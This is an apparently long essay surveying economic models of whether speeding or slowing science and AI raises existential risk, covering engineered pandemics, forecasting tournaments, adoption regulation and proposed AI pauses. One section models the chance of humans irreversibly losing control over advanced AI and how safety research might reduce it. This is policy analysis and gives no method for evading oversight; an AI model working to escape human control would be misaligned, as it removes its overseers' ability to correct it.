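The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a period of unusual danger that will end if people survive it. He argues that writers on existential risk often rely on this idea without defending it. If the idea is false, reducing today's risk is worth far less.

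According to *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but doesn't think it succeeds. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, risk depends on how much people consume, but Thorstad says the worst dangers probably come from new technology. People could consume less and still be in danger from an engineered virus.

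Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts examined the same draft in a series of forum posts, and one of these, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, gives a partial reply to this objection. Ideas in academic papers do no direct damage, and a civilization might safely know how to make nuclear weapons if it never built any. The danger comes from production, which a society can choose to limit. The post calls this judgement speculative. The argument seems more plausible for nuclear weapons, which need large factories and rare materials, than for a virus that a small group could make from published instructions.

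The 2024 model partly answers Thorstad's complaint, because better technology now raises the hazard directly if people go on consuming the same share of what they could. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new version is robust to his criticism. But they still assume that β is greater than α, so that a rich enough society can always reduce the dangers of its own inventions by spending more on safety. They give reasons to expect a rich society to want more safety, but a time of perils also requires that spending can provide it. Spending could not do so if some technology let a few people destroy the world and there were no way to stop them at any level of spending.

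The economists have some evidence on how effective spending is now. Their estimate of β draws on work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who think $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Spending about 0.064% of the world's consumption would thus reduce the risk by at least 5%, which implies a β of more than 86. Even if the estimate were far too optimistic, safety would be cheap at present. But the first measures are usually the cheapest, so this is little evidence of whether a society could remove nearly all of the danger, which it must do to survive for ever.

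Snodin concluded in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* that some common objections to the 2020 draft were weak but others were strong, and that the paper shouldn't change people's views much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since fixed part of the model. The result about state risks doesn't depend on a Kuznets curve, since faster progress can't lower the chance of survival as long as the hazard depends only on technology. Without the curve, however, there is less reason to expect cumulative risk to be finite, and if it is infinite, a temporary acceleration doesn't affect survival.

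### Governments that don't respond

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner acts for everyone and always chooses the best policy, which real governments don't do. The gap appears large, going by Shulman and Thornley's figures. If spending $400 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 8 million lives on average, at $50,000 each. American agencies would pay 200 times as much to save a life. A planner who accepted these figures would already be spending the money, instead of waiting 25 years as in the simulation.

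One reason for the gap is that a country pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit. Competition between countries widens the gap. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, a commenter argued that fear of being conquered can drive governments to develop dangerous weapons however rich they are. Getting richer won't solve the problem unless countries can settle their conflicts and understand the risks well. If they can, they could have both high consumption and very low risk.

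Faster growth can lower cumulative risk even under bad policy. Suppose the planner counts only a tenth of the benefits of safety. With the simulation's parameters and the value of the future held constant, the planner starts spending on safety about 75 years later. From then on, the hazard at each level of technology is about six times what it would be under the best policy. But humanity still becomes safer as it gets richer, so faster growth still lowers the cumulative risk. Bad policy reverses this result only if safety measures fail to keep up when technology moves faster.

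An arms race might cause this. If each government matches its rivals' spending on weapons, faster growth could simply lead to more weapons on every side. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that severe and lasting policy failures could make slower progress safer, and they call for more research on how governments handle dangerous technology.

They also warn against using their paper to oppose regulation, and mention the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* attacks calls for heavy regulation of AI. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. Someone who wants faster progress but would resist that regulation can't rely on this part of the argument.

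### Safety that improves with the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety improves on a fixed schedule. The hazard at any time is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls with the square of time. Neither discoveries nor delays in technology change how fast this factor falls.

The effect is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, and 50 years of safety work would cut it to a quarter if technology stood still. Technology grows in proportion to (1 + t/50)^n, where t is the number of years from now and n sets the pace. The cumulative risk is then 0.05/(1 − n), as long as n is below 1:

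| Pace of technology (n) | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no progress) | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

Stagnation is the safest choice in this model. In the earlier model it made catastrophe certain, because the hazard was assumed to stay the same if technology stopped. If people could still make treaties and settle conflicts with existing technology, the hazard could keep falling.

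In practice, speeding up technology would probably bring some safety measures forward and leave others on schedule. With n = 0.5, moving technology ahead by one year while safety stays on schedule adds about 0.0003 to the cumulative risk. Moving both ahead by a year lowers it by 0.001. The effects cancel out if safety moves ahead by three months for every year that technology does. With n = 0.9, safety has to move ahead by about five months. In this example, faster progress can lower risk even if safety moves ahead less than half as much as technology.

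Safety depends more on the passage of time for some dangers than for others. Better vaccines and faster ways to detect new diseases come from research, so general progress brings them forward. Trust between rival governments and the experience that regulators need may take decades to build, whatever the state of technology. The risk from faster progress also depends on how long safety measures lag behind technology. If they catch up within a few years, an advance leaves society exposed only for that time.

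*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on a forum about progress, describes the choice between stagnation and progress as a choice between two kinds of risk. It agrees that it is a mistake to assume a society stays safe when its technology stands still, but adds that stagnation isn't always more dangerous than progress.

### Why artificial intelligence may be an exception

Some writers on AI think safety depends more on time than on wealth. In the 2019 discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked how Aschenbrenner's conclusion fitted with two arguments for slower growth. Both arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.

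Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued that a safe AGI is harder to build than an unsafe one and gets less effort. Slower growth would give people more time to correct this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, argued that many people can work on an unsafe AGI at once, while safety research depends more on ideas that have to come one after another. He also thought more computing power would help unsafe AGI more than safe AGI. A richer world can hire more researchers and buy more computers, but these do little to speed up work that has to be done in sequence.

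Suppose an unsafe AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years to build, and making one safe takes between 10 and 30 years, with every duration equally likely, however many people work on it. With 50 researchers, the unsafe AGI takes 20 years, and there is a 50% chance that the safety work is finished by then. With 5% more researchers, it would take about 19 years, and the chance would fall to about 45%. Even a small increase in speed matters here, because any lead safety research has may be short.

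General growth would also affect AI less than this example might suggest. If annual growth rose from 2% to 2.1%, society would be only about 2% richer after 20 years. Unless AI companies spent most of the extra money, AGI would arrive only slightly earlier. Some safety research also depends on technology. Bostrom expects researchers to learn quickly by studying a powerful system, but they can't do that until the system exists. Yudkowsky's argument applies only to the research that people could do beforehand.

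In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century was about 10% from AI, about 3% from dangers that nobody has foreseen, and about 6% from the other dangers that people create. The risk from this last group works out to about 0.06% a year. If a slowdown delayed all technology by a year, humanity would live with those dangers for a year longer, which would add about 0.06 percentage points of risk. Over half of this comes from engineered pandemics, and some of that danger depends on biotechnology that doesn't exist yet, so the added risk could be lower.

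To make up for 0.06 points, the delay would have to lower AI risk from 10% to 9.94%. In the cases Bostrom considers, safety research often removes between 1% and 10% of the remaining risk each year. If it removes 10% a year, the delay makes humanity safer as long as more than 6% of that safety progress would continue while other technology was on hold. If it removes 1% a year, more than 60% would have to continue. If safety research were that slow and also depended mostly on new technology, a general slowdown would make humanity less safe.

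## Estimates of what a year of science is worth, risks included

Most economists who study innovation think technological progress is slower than it should be, because inventors pay the full cost of their research but receive only part of its benefits. Competitors copy a new product, customers gain more from it than they pay, and later inventors build on the idea. Suppose a new material would cost $10 million to develop and would earn its inventor $8 million, but would be worth $50 million to society as a whole. No company would develop it, although society would gain $40 million.

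Competition can also make progress too fast. If a company finds a slightly cheaper way to make a machine, it may take the whole market from its rivals. Its profits could be enormous even though society saves only a little. Several teams may also race to make the same discovery when one would have been enough. Economists therefore have to measure whether the benefits that innovators don't capture outweigh this waste.

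### The return on research

Early studies compared the costs and benefits of particular inventions. The economist Zvi Griliches found in 1958 that each dollar spent developing hybrid corn had brought $7 in benefits. But researchers tend to choose successful inventions for such studies, and they can't easily trace all the effects of a discovery as general as electricity.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid both problems by looking at the whole economy. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who studied the risks of AI.) Their total for research spending includes failed projects, and when one company takes business from another, the gain and the loss cancel out in national output.

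They imagine that the United States stops all research and development for a year and then resumes with the same projects. Every later improvement in productivity arrives a year late, so this is the reverse of a one-year advance. The country saves one year's research spending and loses one year's growth from its income in every later year. The benefit per dollar of research is

ρ = (g/r) / (x/y)

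where g is the growth rate of income per person, r is the discount rate, and x/y is the share of national income spent on research. With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7%, each dollar brings $13.30 in benefits. That is equivalent to an investment paying 67% a year.

Jones and Summers then change the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
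| Original calculation | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Costs include the equipment and buildings needed to use new ideas | $4.00 |
| Growth is 0.65 points higher because official figures overstate inflation | $18.10 |
| Benefits include longer lives | $15.80 to $31.90 |

They conclude that it is hard to find a return below $4, even with very conservative assumptions. But combining two of their corrections, for a 20-year delay and for the full cost of new equipment, gives a return of about $2.60.

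These are average returns, but a decision about speed depends on the return to a little more research. Additional research may be less productive if the best projects already have funding. Jones and Summers estimate that an extra dollar of research spending returns between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on how much today's discoveries help later ones. These figures exclude delays and equipment costs. Including both lowers the bottom estimate to about $1.10, not counting longer lives or benefits to other countries. The case for more research is still good on most assumptions, but it is less secure than the $13 figure suggests.

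### A one-year pause in science

None of these figures account for the possibility that research helps somebody cause a catastrophe. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Matt Clancy on whether science is good* that he used to be frustrated when people didn't take the value of science as given. He came to think that taking it for granted was a mistake.

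Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs the benefits of science against the danger of engineered viruses. He assumes that new knowledge will make it much easier for small groups to create deadly viruses, probably starting in the late 2030s. From then on, everyone faces an extra yearly risk of death, d. He calls this period the "time of perils", a phrase that other writers use for all existential dangers together. If the world paused science for a year, the period would begin a year later.

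A simple version of his model involves a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. The danger begins when the child is born. Pausing science for a year would spare the child one year of danger. If the child died, the grandchild would never be born, so the pause protects two lives and is worth 2d lifetimes. But the benefits of science take so long to arrive that only the grandchild would miss them. If x is the proportion that a year of science adds to the value of the grandchild's life through higher income, and y is the proportion it adds through better health, the gain and loss are equal when

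2d = x + y

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%. He values a year of life at twice a year's income, so x is 0.125%. Life expectancy has been rising by about four months a year, and he credits science with 56% of that. Science's share adds 0.26% to a life of 73 years, so y is 0.26%. The break-even value of d is therefore about 0.19% a year. If the parent valued a year of life at six times a year's income, as Charles Jones does, x would be smaller and the break-even value of d would fall to about 0.15%.

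In the full model, new science takes 20 years to produce useful technology, which takes another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. Clancy also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict the effects of science. Most of that 2% comes from advanced AI, and the rest from catastrophes and major economic changes. The 2% chance has the same effect as a 2% discount rate, so benefits that arrive after 74 years count for 22% of their full value.

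In his preferred version, the break-even risk is 0.13% a year, roughly the share of the world's population that died because of covid-19 in 2021. Science would therefore be worth continuing unless the new viruses killed that many people every year.

### What the forecasters expected

Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The other 80 were experts on various subjects, only 14 of whom specialized in biosecurity. Participants discussed their forecasts in groups and could earn prizes for accuracy.

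One question asked for the probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period:

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Biosecurity experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Clancy turns these forecasts into yearly risks. He adjusts for forecasters who expected few pandemics because they thought AI would transform the world or humanity would already be extinct. He then looks for a year when a sudden jump in danger would fit the forecasts, and chooses 2038 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the experts. To estimate deaths, he assumes that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of people kill 2% on average, and that larger ones that humanity survives kill 20%.

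The forecasts are only weak evidence that the danger will rise sharply. The change in yearly risk is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, and Clancy admits that the forecasters may not have expected a time of perils.

### The results

Clancy measures the value of science by comparing a dollar spent on it with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Without any new biological danger, science does 69 times as much good. The danger changes the results as follows:

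| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Value of a dollar spent on science, relative to the cash gift | 68 | 48 |
| Extra risk of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the long future at which a pause becomes better | 19,000 years | 95 years |

If we count only the deaths extinction would cause, science is worth continuing under either forecast. The superforecasters' risk estimate is about one sixtieth of the break-even risk, and the experts' estimate is less than a third of it. Assuming the danger starts immediately instead of in 15 years makes little difference. In a simpler version of the model, it lowers the break-even risk only from 0.15% to 0.13%.

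The verdict can change if we count the long future that extinction would destroy. The last row of the table measures that future in years of well-being for everyone alive today. On the experts' forecasts, a year of science is worth about eight days of the world's well-being, but it adds a 1 in 4,400 chance of extinction. The expected loss equals the gain if the future is worth about 95 years (4,400 times eight days). On the superforecasters' forecasts, the gain is about 11 days and the added chance of extinction is 1 in 625,000, so the future would have to be worth about 19,000 years for the two to be equal.

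Someone who expects civilization to last another 700 years, as Tyler Cowen does, should therefore favor a pause if the experts are right and oppose it if the superforecasters are. For someone who expects a billion good years, even the risk the superforecasters estimate is far too high, since it means losing 1,600 years on average to gain 11 days.

Discounting has a similar effect. If incomes keep growing by 1% a year and the population stays constant, a pause is better under the experts' forecasts at any discount rate below about 1.4%, and under the superforecasters' forecasts only at rates below about 0.05%.

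### Clancy's own verdict

Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. Participants in the tournament also predicted one another's answers, and those who predicted best gave lower estimates of existential risk. Among the experts, the most accurate fifth put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1.1%, compared with 32% for the least accurate fifth. Clancy also suspects that many experts are pessimistic in general. The third of participants who worried most about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% for the third who worried least.

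He also cites a 2014 study in which specialists estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their central estimates added up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, but apparently only one occurred. This is slight evidence that the specialists overestimated the risk, since one more attack would have made their central estimates seem fairly accurate.

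He gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. Even if they are, he thinks there is a 50% chance that dangerous viruses could be made without further discoveries in biology, in which case a pause wouldn't delay them. He also thinks there is a 50% chance that faster science would help end the danger sooner. Multiplying 25% by 50% twice leaves about a 6% chance that the extinction risk makes faster science harmful. He concludes that faster science is very probably good, and that people should promote science and work to reduce its dangers as separate goals.

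Clancy acknowledges that a 6% chance of serious harm could still outweigh a 94% chance of modest benefits, but he declines to calculate the average because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. Using his numbers, if science has no effect on extinction in the favorable cases, a pause becomes better once the future is worth about 1,900 years. That is much closer to the experts' 95 years than to the superforecasters' 19,000. The figure would be higher if faster science prevented extinction in some of those cases.

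The experts matter so much because their estimate of extinction risk is 143 times the superforecasters'. Someone who was 99% sure that the superforecasters were right, and who made neither of Clancy's other two adjustments, would still favor a pause if the future were worth about 8,000 years. People who care about the distant future could therefore ignore the experts only if Clancy's reasons for preferring the superforecasters were almost conclusive.

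### How reliable the extinction forecasts are

The extinction figures are also the least reliable part of the data. Clancy values the tournament because participants could hear and answer one another's arguments. But the organizers worried about spreading dangerous information, so they asked about extinction from engineered pathogens in separate surveys before and after the main tournament. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.1% to 0.01% between the two surveys, while the experts' stayed at 1%. With the earlier figure, the superforecasters' threshold would be about 1,900 years instead of 19,000.

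Later results give little reason to prefer either group. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall. Giving both groups equal weight and keeping Clancy's other probabilities the same lowers the threshold from 1,900 to about 900 years. But accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of who is right about extinction by 2100.

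### Does science cause the danger?

Clancy assumes that a year without science delays the danger by a full year, although it reduces technological progress by only a quarter. Companies would keep developing products from existing knowledge during a pause, and he counts this when he estimates the lost income. People trying to make dangerous viruses could use existing knowledge too. If the pause delayed the danger by only three months, the threshold under the experts' forecasts would rise from 95 to about 480 years. He assumes a full year's delay because biology still depends heavily on academic research, but he does not measure how much a pause would delay dangerous viruses in particular.

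He also assumes that the dangerous period ends on a date that science can't change, so a pause shortens that period in his main model. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, by contrast, slower progress lengthens it.

Some evidence suggests that science could help end the danger. Researchers moved quickly to study covid-19, which accounted for about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020. They also started more clinical trials than they normally would for a disease expected to kill as many people. After Clancy's adjustments, the experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41% before 2050 to 0.13% afterwards. Nobody asked the experts how much of this decline would come from science.

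Better science might also make the dangerous period safer without ending it. Clancy calculates that a year of extra progress would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to make up for starting the danger a year earlier. He assumes the present era will last about 50 years on average, and one extra year of danger is 2% of that. If the average were 500 years, a cut of 0.2% would be enough. He estimates that a year of science reduces ordinary mortality by about 0.26%. If it reduced yearly extinction risk by the same percentage, faster science would raise the overall risk of extinction in the 50-year case and slightly lower it in the 500-year case.

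### What newer forecasts change

Newer forecasts suggest that AI may bring the biological danger sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated how large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, affect this risk. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems.

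These figures can't simply replace Clancy's, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is 800 times smaller than one that kills 1% of humanity, and the study's headline figures don't show how often a small epidemic would become a huge one. But they offer a check on his result. In his reading of the superforecasters, the risk of dying in an engineered pandemic roughly doubles when the time of perils begins. If it rose fivefold instead, the extra risk of death would be about 0.008% a year, still a sixteenth of the break-even level.

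If AI is what makes biological weapons easier to build, pausing academic biology would delay them less. Clancy put the chance that no further discoveries are needed at 50%. Raising that chance to 80% would cut his estimate of the chance that faster science is harmful from 6% to 2.5%. The new forecasts therefore point to greater danger, but they weaken the case for slowing science as a whole to reduce it.

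Faster AI progress would also reduce the expected benefits. Participants in the tournament, especially the superforecasters, underestimated how quickly AI would improve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Clancy's 2% yearly chance of a complete break with past trends includes 1.6% for transformative AI, a figure he based on other sources. If the total were 4%, benefits that arrive after 74 years would count for about 5% of their full value instead of 22%. The danger would be discounted much less because it begins in about 15 years. By a rough calculation, the break-even risk of death would fall from 0.13% a year to between 0.03% and 0.04%. The experts' forecast of 0.0385% would then be close to the break-even level, even for someone who gave no weight to the distant future.

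## Slowing down to learn and to adjust

Clancy had to choose between the superforecasters and the biosecurity experts because nobody yet knows how dangerous the new viruses will be. If a few more years would show who was right, waiting could be better than acting on a guess. Economists have made this argument about new technologies in general. They have also argued that people who lose their jobs to a technology need time to find new ones. Neither argument depends on extinction or on how much the distant future counts, so both can appeal to someone who expects progress to be good in the long run. Most of the economists' models concern how quickly society adopts a technology, not how quickly researchers invent it.

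### The value of waiting for information

Suppose a new technology brings benefits worth 1 in each of two decades. There is a 20% chance that it also does harm worth 4 in each decade. On average, a decade of use is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, so adopting the technology at once is worth 0.4 over the two decades. Suppose also that society can't give the technology up once it has adopted it, and that ten years of study would show whether it is harmful. A society that waits gets nothing in the first decade and then adopts the technology only if it is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, twice as much as adopting at once.

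Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open an option value. If society learned nothing during the first decade, waiting would be worth only 0.2, so the chance to decide later with better information adds 0.6. The calculation uses plain averages, so this result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

The result does require that adoption is permanent and that study can reveal the harm. If society can withdraw a harmful technology after ten years, adopting it now is worth 0.2 in the first decade and 0.8 in the second. If only use reveals the harm, a society that waits knows no more in ten years than it does today:

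| | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Study reveals the harm, adoption is permanent | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Study reveals the harm, society can withdraw the technology | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Only use reveals the harm, adoption is permanent | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Only use reveals the harm, society can withdraw the technology | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Delay also deprives society of a technology's benefits in the meantime. Even when study reveals the harm and adoption is permanent, waiting a decade is better only if the chance of harm is above one in seven.

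### Why faster improvement can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy, such as AI. In their main example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, in which the technology turns out to have very harmful uses. (They doubled a survey figure of 10% for existential risk from AI to allow for lesser harms.) If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology by then can't stop using it, and they suffer damage worth one to five times what the technology produces for them.

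Each year without a disaster is good news. With these numbers, the chance that one is still to come falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output from using it exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies, and ρ is the discount rate. μ is the chance that a disaster is still to come, λ is its yearly probability if it is coming, η is the chance of getting stuck, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The bracket is the total loss to a stuck sector, which is the old technology's output in all later years plus the damage beyond what the new technology produces.

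Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising finding is that society should adopt a dangerous technology more slowly if it improves faster. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power. At their discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at $1 a year is worth $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, but $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster improvement also makes the benefits larger, but most of them come far in the future, so a short delay gives up few of them.

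If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6%, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%. But by their formula, the safest sectors should adopt the faster technology sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, because it soon produces much more than the old one. Only sectors with more to lose should wait longer than they would for the slower technology.

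The long waits depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so an early delay forgoes almost no benefit. The 3.8% growth rate is also just below the discount rate, which makes the present value of distant losses enormous. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's own output, the finding reverses, and faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

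Left to themselves, firms would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company might even profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax each sector's use of the technology by the expected harm that its firms don't bear. If a government can't set a different tax for every sector, they suggest banning the technology where it could do the most harm until the danger is small enough, while letting other sectors use it.

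### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns as time passes, and is just as likely to find out about a disaster if nobody uses the technology as if everybody does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can often recognize possible misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where society finds out about harm only by using the technology.

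In Gans's model, wider use makes any harm more likely to show. If society can also withdraw the technology, this is a reason to hurry. In the two-decade example, such a technology is worth trying at up to a 40% chance of harm. Without the chance to learn, it would not be worth using above 25%. (The draft of January 2024 prints a higher limit because of a sign error.)

If adoption is permanent, a partial trial may be best. Suppose using the technology in two thirds of the economy gives a two-thirds chance of detecting any harm. With a 20% chance of harm, the trial is worth 0.47, compared with 0.4 for full adoption and 0.2 for waiting. A trial can be worthwhile even for a technology that looks harmful on average. At a 27% chance of harm, full adoption would lose 0.16, but using the technology in 45% of the economy, and expanding if no harm appears, would gain about 0.08. Learning by doing therefore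 leads optimists to start with less than full adoption, and leads some pessimists to try a technology they would otherwise avoid.

How well tests can replace actual use depends on the kind of harm. Tests work well for drugs and buildings, which behave much the same in a trial as they do afterwards, but less well when the harm depends on how millions of people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless at first but change people's behaviour once everybody uses it. Tests can also make a technology look worse than it is. Gans suggests that AI might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, but later give them new, personalised ways of learning.

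Gans also considers what governments should do before they know whether a technology is harmful. If they invest in cybersecurity or in help for people who lose their jobs, the technology can do less damage, so they gain less from learning about the harm early. He also recommends paying for research on several AI designs, because discovering that the dominant design is harmful is of little use without an alternative.

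### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Some harms appear only with both use and time. A drug's side effects might show only after many people have taken it for years, so neither a laboratory nor a rapid launch would reveal them quickly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning from both use and the passage of time. In its model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and a firm decides at each date how far to scale it up but can't scale it down again. The firm may know more than the regulator, and its share of the gains is at least as large as its share of the harm.

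Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator's best policy is a speed limit. At each date, she works out how far she would scale up the technology herself, given what she knows, and forbids the firm to go further. She changes the limit as evidence comes in, and the firm may always go more slowly without penalty. No other policy has a better worst case, whatever the firm knows and however eager it is.

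The proof relies on the firm being at least as eager as society. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than her own plan. If the firm stays below the limit, it has either learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open. Since society has at least as much reason for caution, it benefits from the firm's restraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, no other policy both offers the same guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. A firm that expects a rule to change may race ahead, or hold back, to influence the next rule.

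Their result would fail if the firm were more cautious than society. Inventors often receive only a small share of the benefits of their inventions, but this does not make them more cautious than society if they bear an equally small share of the damage. A firm that received 10% of the gains and paid for all the damage would move too slowly, and a speed limit could not make it move faster. The theorems also do not determine how high the limit should be. If society could withdraw a technology cheaply, the best limit might be so high that it never slowed anyone down.

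In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that they could agree on safety rules. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the call was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. But a good outcome doesn't show that going ahead was the right decision. In the two-decade example, society should wait even though the technology turns out to be safe four times out of five.

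Scaling up slowly can also give people time to make a dangerous technology safe, for example by developing vaccines or passing laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit is still the best policy in that case, as long as harms don't become easier to prevent as the technology spreads. How much slower the limit should be depends on how much people would achieve with the extra time.

### How much an AI slowdown could achieve

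In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed several ways to slow the leading AI companies. One is a temporary pause in improving their best models. Another is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Companies could also be required to use models nine months behind the latest ones for their own research. Independent assessors could enforce a ceiling on existential risk, for example 1% a month for each company. The group thinks that if the leading country's companies stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

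Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on the risk of irreversibly losing human control over AI and a delay of no more than a year. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything 18 months later, with a 75% chance of such a loss on the way. Computing power doubles every six months. Each month, safety research with its usual share of that power removes 8.3% of the danger from all later models. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments and Gan's illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

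The ceiling in the scenario is a combined hazard of 4.9% a month for three companies. Without protection, the final model would bring a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. This takes about 17 months even if all computing power goes to safety. The companies have 30 months, the usual 18 plus a permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep the hazard under the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

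One plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. It then has four times as much computing power at each stage as it would have had without the delay, so work that would have taken half its computing power takes only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

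The ceiling alone guarantees far less than this. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than the risk at full speed. The plan does better because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until close to the end.

If safety research achieves nothing, developing AI more slowly makes things worse, because the world spends longer with dangerous systems. In Gan's scenario, cutting the share of computing power for development from 50% to 7.7% would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A one-year pause at the start would still lower it by almost 5 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and the company would then pass through the most dangerous stages faster. But the pause could be harmful if moving faster is itself dangerous enough.

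The best time to pause depends on whether early lessons still apply to later models. If they do, a one-year pause for safety research works best at the start and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half of the knowledge is lost along the way and research becomes three times as productive, the best pause starts after nine months and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe. This timing is closer to Bostrom's advice to pause once the system exists.

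Gan optimistically assumes that safety research removes 8.3% of the danger each month, or about 64% a year. If it removed 25% a year, one of the rates Bostrom assumes during a pause, research would be 28% as productive as in Gan's scenario, and the two promises could not both be kept.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan summarizes it, slower gains in AI capability could give researchers an extra year or two to test AI systems, understand how they work inside, and make them pursue the goals their developers intend. Amodei also argues that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, this answers the worry that a pause would teach nothing. But the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need less than two years to catch up, so a two-year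 delay would probably require rivals to slow down too.

Others reject a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need one and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. According to the Associated Press, President Trump vowed later that month never to "stifle" AI. Zuckerberg's approach has the advantage that a company knows its own models best. But a company that decides alone has little reason to consider harm to anyone but its customers and owners, which is why Acemoglu and Lensman expect firms to move too fast.

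### Rivals who don't slow down

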